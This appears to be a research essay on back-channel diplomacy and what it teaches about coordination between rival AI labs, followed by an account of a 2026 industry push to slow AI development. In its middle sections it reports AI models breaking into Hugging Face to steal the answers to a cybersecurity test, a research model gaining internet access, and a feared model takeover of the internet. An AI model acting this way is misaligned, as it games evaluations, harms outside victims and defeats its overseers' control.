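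Go-betweens help when leaders can't or won't meet. Meeting would have been politically disastrous for Adams and the British prime minister, John Major, and Pruitt doubts that they would have believed each other. Adams's messages went through John Hume, a moderate Irish nationalist, then Irish government officials, then British officials, each of whom trusted the next. A go-between can also present a proposal as their own idea, which avoids reactive devaluation. But messages can change on the way, so careful leaders check them through a second channel. During the Oslo talks, Israel asked President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt whether the Palestinian negotiator really spoke for his leader, Yasser Arafat.

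None of this binds anyone, as Wanis-St. John acknowledges in *An Assessment of Back Channel Diplomacy*. A back channel may therefore be enough in an assurance game, but usually not in a prisoner's dilemma. Pruitt also argues that opponents start to talk only when they think they can get an acceptable deal and have a reason to stop fighting. That reason may be that fighting looks hopeless, too costly or too risky, or that a powerful outsider is pushing them to talk. A lab leader who expects to win the race soon has little reason to open a channel.

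### Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin, October 1962

President Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had met once before the Cuban missile crisis, in Vienna in 1961. Hall and Yarhi-Milo cite that meeting as a case where a personal impression made a leader doubt the other's sincerity. Sixteen months later, the two governments still reached an agreement under extreme pressure.

On October 27, 1962, Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in exchange for removing the Soviet missiles from Cuba. Kennedy was willing to give up the Jupiters, which were nearly obsolete, but a public trade would have looked like sacrificing an ally under threat. That evening, his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, at the Justice Department. Robert Kennedy repeated the public offer that the United States would promise not to invade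 Cuba if the Soviets removed their missiles. He added privately that the Jupiters would be gone within four or five months, as long as the Soviet government never mentioned this as part of the deal. He wanted an answer the next day, Sunday, and that morning Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on the radio.

Dobrynin then brought Robert Kennedy a letter from Khrushchev that spelled out the understanding about Turkey. Kennedy gave it back and, according to Dobrynin's report, said that such a letter might become public one day and ruin his political career. The United States removed the last Jupiter missiles in April 1963.

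Robert Kennedy had little reason to trust what Soviet messengers told him. For more than a year he had met regularly with Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer in Washington. The two were on friendly terms, and Bolshakov had passed on assurances that Soviet weapons in Cuba were purely defensive. Dobrynin had told Kennedy much the same in September. Neither man appears to have known about the missiles, so Kennedy could have judged correctly that both were sincere and still have been wrong about Khrushchev.

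The October deal worked because it required little trust. The Americans could photograph the sites in Cuba from the air and count the missiles on the ships taking them home. The Soviet Union had to wait months for the Jupiter missiles to be removed, but it could find out whether they had gone. If they hadn't, it could have embarrassed the president by revealing his secret offer, which gave the Americans a reason to keep their promise.

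It is less clear that the meeting ended the crisis. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found that before Dobrynin's report arrived, Khrushchev had already told his colleagues he wanted to withdraw the missiles. The private offer may mainly have made the decision easier to accept.

Another channel during the same crisis rested mostly on a misunderstanding. John Scali, an American television journalist, met Aleksandr Feklisov, the senior Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, and then told the White House about possible terms for a deal that they had discussed. White House officials thought the terms were an offer from Khrushchev. Feklisov had no authority to make one, and each man later said that the other had proposed the terms. An AI executive who hears through a friend that a competitor "would be open to slowing down" should ask whether the competitor's chief executive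 knows about it.

Keeping the Turkish concession secret did lasting harm. Vice President Lyndon Johnson was among the officials who didn't know about it. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later admitted that the secrecy had misled colleagues and successors into believing that firmness alone had made Khrushchev back down.

### Kissinger and Dobrynin on arms limits

Dobrynin also took part in the longest-running back channel of the Cold War. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, began meeting him privately in February 1969 and kept much of what they discussed from the State Department. Nixon was closer to Kissinger than to his secretary of state, William Rogers, and gave Kissinger more freedom to negotiate.

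Official talks on limiting nuclear weapons began that November. Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, led the American delegation. The talks stalled because the Soviet Union wanted to limit missile defenses first, while the United States wanted to limit the missiles as well. Kissinger and Dobrynin broke the deadlock in early 1971 by agreeing to work on a treaty on defenses together with some limits on offensive weapons. The two governments announced the agreement on May 20. Smith had learned of the private negotiations only about a day earlier.

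The specialists had no part in the conversation, so they could not warn Kissinger about the details. When Dobrynin asked whether the limits would cover missiles on submarines, Kissinger said the United States could accept it either way, although Smith's delegation had been trying to include them. Kissinger later had to bargain to get them back in. The 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 such missiles on 62 modern submarines and the United States up to 710 on 44.

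Kissinger argued that even a high limit on submarines was better than none, because the Soviet Union was building them quickly and the United States was not. The United States was also ahead in bombers and in missiles that carried several warheads. The final terms may have been acceptable, as he claimed, but he had given up a bargaining position without involving the people who understood it. The unequal numbers also helped Senator Henry Jackson win a resolution demanding equal limits in any future treaty.

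The Soviets also seem to have kept their negotiators better informed. Wanis-St. John notes that a leader who controls two channels can test a different proposal in each and compare the reactions. If only one side's official negotiators know about both channels, that side has an advantage. Kissinger added to the risk in Moscow in April 1972 by relying on a Soviet interpreter.

Still, the private channel did what the official one had failed to do for more than a year. The treaty limiting missile defenses, which both governments signed in May 1972, lasted 30 years. Smith's delegation and its Soviet counterpart had worked out most of the text, so the treaty depended on a private breakthrough followed by a lot of specialist work in the official talks.

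### Oslo and the cost of leaving people out

The Oslo talks of 1993 did not have that second stage. Israel had kept the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) out of the official peace talks in Washington, which had made no progress since 1991. In January 1993 PLO officials began meeting secretly in Norway with two Israeli professors who were in close touch with their government. The government could have disowned them at any time. After five rounds, the government sent its own officials to the remaining seven. By August the two sides had agreed on a declaration that provided for limited Palestinian self-government, and Israel and the PLO were ready to recognize each other.

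They got that far partly by postponing the hardest issues, which were Palestinian refugees, Jerusalem, Israeli settlements, borders and the status of a Palestinian state. They also left out many of the people who would have to make the agreement work. According to the Palestinian negotiator Hassan Asfour, the Israeli army took a harder line in the next round of talks because it had played no part in Oslo. Settlers kept moving into the West Bank. Hamas attacked Israelis, and in November 1995 an Israeli extremist assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin, the agreement's most important supporter. People who set out to wreck a peace agreement in this way are known as spoilers.

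Secrecy keeps people who want to block a deal away only until the signing ceremony, when they learn about it all at once. They can then object to how the leaders made the deal as well as to its terms. Uri Savir, Israel's chief negotiator at Oslo, later said that relying on back channels had detached the negotiators from public opinion.

Putting the agreements into practice was also difficult. In 1995 a small secret team settled the main ideas of a further accord. Delegations of about 100 people on each side then tried to work out the details, but they did not always know what the secret team had understood. The leaders repeatedly went back to private talks to solve such problems. The Program on Negotiation's *The Pros and Cons of Back-Channel Negotiations* quotes Wanis-St. John's conclusion that reliance on back channels "only created the need for further back channels".

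Wanis-St. John (2008) has since described the same pattern of exclusion elsewhere, with negotiators leaving out political parties that they assumed would block an agreement and pushing civic groups aside as well. Corredor and Anderson (2024), in *Secrecy, Uncertainty, and Trust*, argue that women are especially likely to be excluded because leaders who need secrecy choose people they already trust, usually men like themselves. In AI, the missing people could include smaller labs, safety staff and the public.

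Pruitt blames the haste and narrowness of the Oslo talks, and thinks negotiators can build broad support through back channels. The Oslo talks took ten months, while the Northern Irish chain ran for about nine years before formal negotiations began. By then it had drawn in most of the groups that could have wrecked an agreement, including armed ones. They settled the final terms in formal talks, and voters approved them in a referendum.

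The comparison is plausible, but it rests on two conflicts that differed in many other ways. Oslo might have collapsed even if the talks had included everyone. Pruitt concedes that including Palestinians from the West Bank would have made the talks longer and harder, and that they might have produced no agreement. A narrow deal may sometimes be the only one available, but its makers should expect to spend years afterward winning over the people they left out.

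### What carries over to AI companies

Lab leaders have audiences, as politicians do. Altman and Amodei both have employees who dislike the other company and investors who watch for signs of weakness, so each would probably speak more freely in private. Recognition matters less for companies than it does in diplomacy. Israel risked a political crisis by meeting with the PLO, but a company concedes nothing important by acknowledging a competitor.

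Antitrust law makes the biggest difference, because it turns trial offers and secrecy, the main advantages of a back channel, into legal risks. Robert Kennedy was being discreet when he handed back Khrushchev's letter, but a jury might take similar behavior by a chief executive as a sign of guilt. The companies could have lawyers attend and keep a record, but the leaders would then be less frank.

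Companies that have sold shares to the public face another limit on secrecy. In the United States, they must generally report a major binding agreement outside their ordinary business within four business days. They may not have to report an informal understanding, but they must not mislead investors about their plans. Kennedy's promise about Turkey stayed secret for years, but the leaders of Anthropic or SpaceX could not safely promise a rival that a long slowdown would stay secret that long.

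Labs also have no diplomatic service. Dobrynin was ambassador in Washington for 24 years and dealt with six presidents, so each new administration found someone who already knew how the channel worked. Foreign ministries keep records of what earlier negotiators offered and have staff who notice when a phrase has changed. A lab may lose most of this knowledge when one executive leaves. Labs' policy and security staff could do some of this work, as they apparently did in the 2026 talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who have worked at more than one lab might make good go-betweens, provided both sides trust them and they can keep a secret.

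AI company leaders could easily repeat Kissinger's mistake over submarines. Two chief executives might agree to delay the release of their next models but forget to say whether their own researchers could keep using them. The agreement would then fail to address what may be the most important use of a new model, speeding up work on the next one. Technical staff would probably notice the omission, but only if the executives consulted them before agreeing.

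The number of companies is also a problem. If two of five labs make a private deal, the other three can keep racing and spoil the deal by taking customers from the two that made it. Including all five labs would address this, but it would also make a leak more likely and look more like a cartel.

Above all, AI labs have no equivalent of the reconnaissance flights over Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis. Robert Kennedy could deal with a messenger who had misled him because the United States could soon check aerial photographs to see whether the missiles were leaving. A lab leader who receives a private promise to slow down may have no way to check it for months.

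Private channels look most useful for emergency warnings. If a lab's model has found a way out of its test environment, the lab needs to reach someone with the authority to act at each competitor, possibly within minutes. The recipients can often check the warning themselves, and the heads of security can pass it on even if their chief executives aren't speaking to each other.

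## Rivals endorse a slowdown: September to December 2026

By about late August 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had opened their own private channel to work on safety. On Saturday, September 12, Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all publicly endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours. They had not reconciled beforehand, and Roose's article on the contempt between OpenAI and Anthropic appeared in The Atlantic that same month.

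This makes the episode a useful test of the competing views. The leaders' opinions of each other seem to have changed very little during 2026, so improved relations can't explain why they agreed in September. Endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out, so their later actions matter more than their statements that day.

### The summer before

On June 17, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had lunch with Trump and other heads of government at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Amodei and Hassabis both wanted the United States to lead a coalition that would shape international rules for AI. Altman proposed an international forum to set standards for testing. Nobody made a binding commitment. The relationship view would predict agreement between Amodei and Hassabis, who are friends, but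 their agreement was limited, since the detailed plans they published around that time called for quite different overseers.

Five days before the lunch, the US government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, and the company had switched them off worldwide to comply. A government could evidently stop a lab within days, regardless of what the labs could promise each other.

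The victims of the break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's models broke in to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The staff petition "Pacing the Frontier" followed on July 28. Its signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and DeepMind's head of safety, Anca Dragan. They asked for help developing the means to slow down, but did not yet ask any company to do so.

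In August, OpenAI delayed work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity risks, and Axios reported that it was also pausing some of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic had come close to a deal to stress-test each other's models before the security incidents, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Musk told The Economist that summer that labs should get a week or two to review a competitor's new model, because competitors understand the technology better than officials do and have a reason to keep each other honest. His plan would make use of the rivalry, since a tester who dislikes a model's owner has good reason to look hard for faults.

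On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had also worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about what many of the researchers believed, and estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Later that week, according to Bloomberg, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering a slowdown, possibly with other labs.

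### September 12, hour by hour

On September 11, Fortune asked Altman why he didn't meet with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis and make a plan. "I think that will happen," he said, adding that he would not announce private discussions in advance. He also said the industry could not let "egos or incentives for profit" get in the way. Fortune published the interview the next day as *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026).

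By then Amodei had gone first. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the sequence for Saturday in Eastern time:

- **10 a.m.** Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a slowdown.
- **About 11 a.m.** Musk quoted it on X and wrote "Dario is right." He had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for the industry to slow down.
- **12:30 p.m.** Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei about the need to "pace the frontier".
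- **7 p.m.** Hassabis wrote that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that he thought a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet in six to 12 months. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two would now make a large difference.

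Amodei proposed three steps, only one of which bound Anthropic: it would admit embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did. The second was common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, which he thought would partly need government support. The third was an attempt at an agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that American companies could not slow down by more than their lead over Chinese projects without being overtaken.

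Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman, the rival Amodei trusts least, thus matched Amodei's only firm commitment the same day. Hassabis, who gets on best with Amodei, offered general approval nine hours after the essay. This is not what we would expect from the relationship view. But Hassabis had given up running DeepMind the month before, and he may have had nothing more to offer without asking Pichai. Musk had a commercial reason to be friendly, because Anthropic is a major customer for his data centers, as Berkowitz noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026).

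Other executives refused to join. Zuckerberg wrote that every lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to "move at the pace required to train its models safely". Huang, whose company sells AI chips, said market forces were enough. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but said "a handful of entities" must not control it, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

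The quick replies make the agreement look more spontaneous than it was. OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks by September 15, when Lehane confirmed it, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. Altman evidently expected some kind of joint plan when he spoke to Fortune. He may have known that Amodei's essay was coming, in which case two and a half hours would have been enough time to write a post.

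### What became of the pact

The plan Altman hinted at was probably for a standards body. OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

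The labs had first wanted the government to take part. According to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the work stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly objected. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would go any further.

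SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting accidents, and set qualifications for auditors. It would also turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. The companies had not decided whether it would test models itself, as a center at the Commerce Department already does. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, who was a White House adviser on AI until June, about running it. Other names under discussion included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Paul Christiano. Appointing someone from outside the labs would reduce Altman and Amodei's need to deal with each other, although Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

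None of these tasks involves limiting how fast AI advances. Altman's remarks suggest that antitrust law is the reason. In an interview on September 11, he said that labs would need antitrust exemptions to talk about slowing down together, but within days he said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to work on safety. The statements are consistent if the joint work was about standards and not about speed. Four consumers still sued the companies that month.

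As of early December, SAFA's target date had not passed, and the labs had not announced any joint limit on speed. On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he asked for a law to set the pace. He would have had less reason to ask if the companies had already agreed on one.

SAFA falls far short of a pact to slow down, but it is more cooperation than one would expect from the leaders' relationships. It also worries people outside the three companies. Meta and most developers of open models would probably not face SAFA's first round of evaluations, but they might later have to meet SAFA standards that others had written.

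### The White House accord

On September 14, Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". On September 29, he signed an AI safety accord with the heads of the companies that had raised those fears.

The idea came from Zuckerberg. He began thinking about it the week before, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to a source who spoke to Semafor for *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). The pledge looks much closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's. It makes each company responsible for its own models, with no obligations to competitors. Each company promises to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of its board read the auditor's findings.

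Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang signed the accord, as did Pichai for Google and Brockman for OpenAI, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Hassabis and Altman, two of the four men who had endorsed a slowdown on September 12, did not sign. Altman was giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference on the day of the signing. Pichai's signature gave rivals more assurance of a lasting commitment than Hassabis's would have, and Brockman's at least indicated that the man running OpenAI's daily operations agreed.

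Trump described the accord, which has no penalties, as "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. AP pointed out that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what it requires. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reported.

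Altman called the accord "much better than nothing" but said that in some sense it "has no real power" (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*). He still expected it to have some force between the companies, because people would point to it. Competitors can use a lab's broken public promise against it with customers, recruits and regulators, and they are more likely to do so if they dislike the lab's leader. But the accord contains no commitment on speed, so a lab can develop AI as fast as it likes without breaking it.

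Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, and Amodei had called for one. All three signed the agreement, so it probably left out the question they disagreed on.

### What the labs did differently

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The day after the pause ended, Altman said that OpenAI had recently paused a training run because it needed more progress on alignment and on monitoring what models do. He was probably describing the same pause, which could have had both causes. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

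OpenAI stopped its most valuable work for 11 days without any assurance that competitors would stop too, which was a real sacrifice. The events of September 12 don't deserve credit for the pause, because OpenAI had already stopped some training in August, before any rival's leader had endorsed a slowdown, and an accident of its own triggered the one in September. OpenAI also kept selling, and in the middle of the pause it announced products designed to make AI more independent. During Altman's keynote, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before its models began hacking other companies. Both the announcement and the report matter to a rival deciding how much to trust OpenAI's new caution.

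At Anthropic, the embedded evaluators had begun work by the end of November. Amodei then announced further measures. The company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and would delay pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh. These measures go beyond Anthropic's September commitment, which covered only the evaluators. They also go against its prospectus, which Mowshowitz had read as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

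The amounts are small by Amodei's own standards. He had argued for an extra year or two, and six weeks is 6% to 12% of that. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, not 14. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every three months and can make no progress during the wait. A 14-day wait would make each cycle about 15% longer, while 60 to 90 days would make it 65% to 100% longer. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait.

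Outsiders also can't easily tell what Anthropic gave up. They hadn't seen its training schedule, and a company can call it a delay when it starts a project six weeks later than it once hoped. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, thinks it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a choice in ways that aren't obvious. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he objects more broadly to Amodei's "race to the top" strategy of staying near the front and setting an example that competitors copy. Amodei admits that this also works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead, so Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could set an example without racing as hard as it does.

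The part of Amodei's strategy that relies on rivals copying Anthropic does help explain Altman's pledge on evaluators. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it. He claims that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If OpenAI had refused evaluators in a week when researchers at both companies were openly frightened, it might have lost some of its own researchers to Anthropic. It could match the pledge for that reason alone, without trusting Amodei to keep his side.

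### Why they agreed when they did

At least four things other than their relationships could have brought the leaders together: the safety incidents, the approaching elections, pressure from staff, and the companies' plans to sell shares. The order of events helps to distinguish between these explanations.

Safety incidents fit best as the original cause. The break-in at Hugging Face came in July, and the three labs began working together some weeks later. Amodei cited the break-in as one of his two reasons and said less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere. The labs could not easily dismiss this evidence as a rival's marketing, because OpenAI had to admit the incident against its own interest. But the break-in can't explain everything, since OpenAI and Anthropic were already close to a deal on cross-testing.

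Coxon's resignation came too late to have started the joint work. It may well explain why the leaders went public that week, as Altman faced questions from his employees and Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon. The petition had already shown in July that the discontent went beyond one researcher. Meta does not fit this explanation easily, because its chief scientist signed the petition and Zuckerberg still rejected a coordinated slowdown.

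The elections were seven weeks away, and members of Congress had begun to think that attacking AI companies would win votes. Berkowitz suggested that restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that failing to do so would show their statements were "another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Anthropic made its largest concessions on November 30, after the voting, which is evidence against an election stunt. The timing doesn't rule out regulatory capture or fear of the new Congress as motives. But a new law was not a very immediate threat in September, because the House was about to leave Washington until after the elections and Congress was unlikely to pass anything before the end of the year.

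Share sales are the least convincing explanation. A chief executive who hopes to sell shares within weeks does not usually announce that his industry may soon lose control of its product. Altman put off OpenAI's offering beyond 2026 on the day the others spoke out, which would have been an expensive choice if his motive was financial. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya thought that Amodei was making a case for stopping open models and concentrating power in Anthropic, which investors might pay for. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the delay and the 14-day wait, but one morning's trading is only weak evidence that shareholders will sometimes accept a little restraint.

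Most likely, the incidents changed how much harm the leaders expected from a race, and their staff and the politics of that week made it embarrassing to be the last to say so. This could have happened without any improvement in the leaders' opinions of each other.

### The predictions and the outcome

| View | What it would predict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships decide | Enemies agree only where they need little trust, and friends agree on more | Altman matched Amodei's firmest pledge, while Hassabis gave general support |
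| Incentives decide | Leaders praise a slowdown, but no lab slows alone | The labs announced no joint limit, but two of them slowed briefly alone |
| Close ties are dangerous | Friendly rivals write private rules that suit themselves | Three labs planned a standards body without government oversight, though two of them are bitter rivals |
| Individual leaders matter | Leaders with similar power choose differently | Musk backed a slowdown and Zuckerberg opposed it, then both signed the accord |

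Altman and Amodei agreed only on things that need little personal trust, as the relationship view holds. Either company can let in evaluators or sign the accord without relying on the other. But this doesn't show that distrust prevented a joint limit on speed. Antitrust law, the lead over China and Trump's opposition were also obstacles, and would have been even if the two men had been close friends.

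A strict version of the structural view is harder to reconcile with these events, because it implies that no lab can risk slowing down by itself, and two of the leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, both did. Fudenberg and Koh's version fits better, because it allows a leading firm to slow down alone for a while when the risk is high. The two labs did roughly that, after incidents that would have raised anyone's estimate of the risk. This is limited evidence for their version, however, since a lab that simply needed time to repair its security would behave in the same way.

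SAFA could become the kind of private rule-maker feared by people who worry about closeness between rivals. But its planners include two companies whose leaders can barely stand each other. Labs can evidently share an interest in writing the rules even when their leaders aren't friends, so keeping the leaders apart would be poor protection against private rule-making.

Musk and Zuckerberg each control their companies almost completely, and they took opposite sides. This is weaker evidence that individual leaders matter than it appears, because their incentives also differed. Musk sells computing power to Anthropic, whereas Meta had little to gain from standards that its competitors were writing. Their disagreement also had no visible effect on what their companies signed.

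In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. The companies' models had found weaknesses in it, which the companies had reported to the government. On December 5 they responded in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

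The same two companies had failed to take a common position in the Pentagon dispute earlier in the year. Nothing suggests that Altman and Amodei liked each other any better by December. But OpenAI could win a large customer by breaking with Anthropic over the Pentagon, while neither company had an obvious way to profit from publishing a method of breaking codes. The cases differ in other ways, and lawyers and security staff may have written the December statement without the chief executives speaking. Still, the two cases are close to the comparison needed to test the structural view, since the incentives changed while the relationship apparently did not, and the companies' behavior changed with the incentives.

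## Coordination that does not depend on who is in charge

Any deal between today's lab leaders may have to outlast their time in charge. Hassabis had already given up running DeepMind when he endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, and OpenAI's board once dismissed Altman without warning. A deal that depends on two leaders keeping their promises to each other ends when either of them leaves. Governments have had this problem for much longer than AI companies, and researchers have studied which of their agreements survive a change of leader. Some institutions have also kept rivals cooperating for decades under leaders who did not choose each other.

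### Promises tied to a leader

In *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, McGillivray and Smith model two countries in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The usual threat in this game is to stop cooperating with a country that cheats. They propose punishing the leader instead, by refusing to cooperate with a leader who cheated but starting afresh with a successor. Citizens lose the benefits of cooperation while the cheat stays in office, which gives them a reason to remove that leader. A leader who can foresee this is less likely to cheat, so other countries can put more trust in a leader who is easy to remove.

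*The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* adds that citizens will remove a leader who cheats only if they would lose less by doing so than they would gain from renewed cooperation. That condition is hard for the labs to meet. In the earlier example, a lab loses 2 points a round when both sides race instead of pacing, and its owners would have to weigh this against what they would lose by replacing their chief executive. OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that they could lose nearly the whole staff if they replaced Altman. Nobody can remove Musk at SpaceX. A rival's refusal to deal with either man after a betrayal would therefore put little pressure on his company to replace him.

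The evidence from alliances is more encouraging. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied military alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001. They looked for new leaders whose support came from different parts of society than their predecessors' had, as when a party backed by unions replaces one backed by business. After such a change, non-democratic governments were more likely to break an alliance before its scheduled end, but in democracies the change had no effect on that likelihood. Similarly, trade stays fairly steady when a democracy changes leaders but falls when an autocracy does.

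Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, explain that the way democracies choose leaders and make policy gives a new leader less reason, and less opportunity, to change course. Their findings are correlations, and keeping an alliance rarely requires a country to hold back in its most important industry. But if companies are similar, a change of leader matters less than a change in the people the leader answers to. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, so Google's commitments have a good chance of surviving the handover from Hassabis. At Anthropic, Amodei stayed, but the company's share sale brought in many new owners. The founders can outvote those owners for now, but would lose that power if most of the founders left.

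### Argentina and Brazil

In the early 1980s, Argentina and Brazil each feared that the other was working toward a nuclear bomb. Both had refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept their most sensitive plants closed to international inspectors. Today, inspectors from each country check the other's nuclear sites, working for a joint body called the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

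The nuclear inspection system shared by Argentina and Brazil grew out of a series of presidential visits. Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil, each the first civilian president after a period of military rule, met at the border town of Foz do Iguaçu in November 1985 and set up a joint working group on nuclear policy. In July 1987, Alfonsín showed Sarney around Pilcaniyeu, a uranium enrichment plant that Argentina had built in secret. That September, before announcing publicly that Brazil could enrich uranium too, Sarney told Alfonsín in a letter. In April 1988, Alfonsín attended the opening of the Brazilian navy's enrichment center. Officials and scientists joined these trips, so the people who would later have to design the inspection system met their counterparts and saw the other country's plants.

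This resembles Wheeler's account of leaders who form a bond. But both presidents had left office by the time their countries turned the visits into inspections. Their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, agreed on a common system of accounting for nuclear materials in November 1990 and created ABACC by treaty in July 1991.

Each plant keeps a record of its nuclear material. The national authorities pass the records to ABACC's headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. ABACC then sends inspectors from the other country to weigh the material, take samples and check seals and cameras. Under a four-way agreement from December 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also inspects the plants and reaches its own conclusions. If one country seriously breaks the treaty, the other may suspend or end it, and must tell the United Nations and the Organization of American States.

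A Brazilian president no longer has to judge whether an Argentine president is honest, because Brazilian experts check the contents of Argentina's enrichment plant against its records. These experts know how such a plant works and have every reason to be thorough. The IAEA guards against the opposite danger, that the two friendly neighbors might start to overlook each other's violations.

The IAEA has also managed to inspect technology that a country wanted to keep secret. In 2004 Brazil put up panels to hide its centrifuges at Resende from inspectors, saying that it wanted to protect the design. Brazil and the IAEA agreed that inspectors could check the material going in and out without fully seeing the machines. AI labs similarly want to protect their model designs, and an inspector could perhaps measure how much computing power a training run uses without learning how the model works.

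ABACC's inspectors have kept working under later presidents who were not friends. Javier Milei called Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva a corrupt communist while running for president of Argentina in 2023, and the two have been on bad terms ever since.

Still, ABACC had an easier job than an inspectorate for AI would have. Argentina and Brazil had not fought each other since the 1850s, and their new civilian governments both wanted more trade and firmer control of their armed forces. Neither government expected that enriching uranium first would let it dominate the other permanently.

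### American nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Eighteen months earlier the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made much the same mistake but caught it in time. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors wrote memos about the danger, but no warning reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

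The utilities that owned America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. They had a good reason to cooperate even if their executives had never met, because the public might not tolerate nuclear power after another accident, whoever caused it. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

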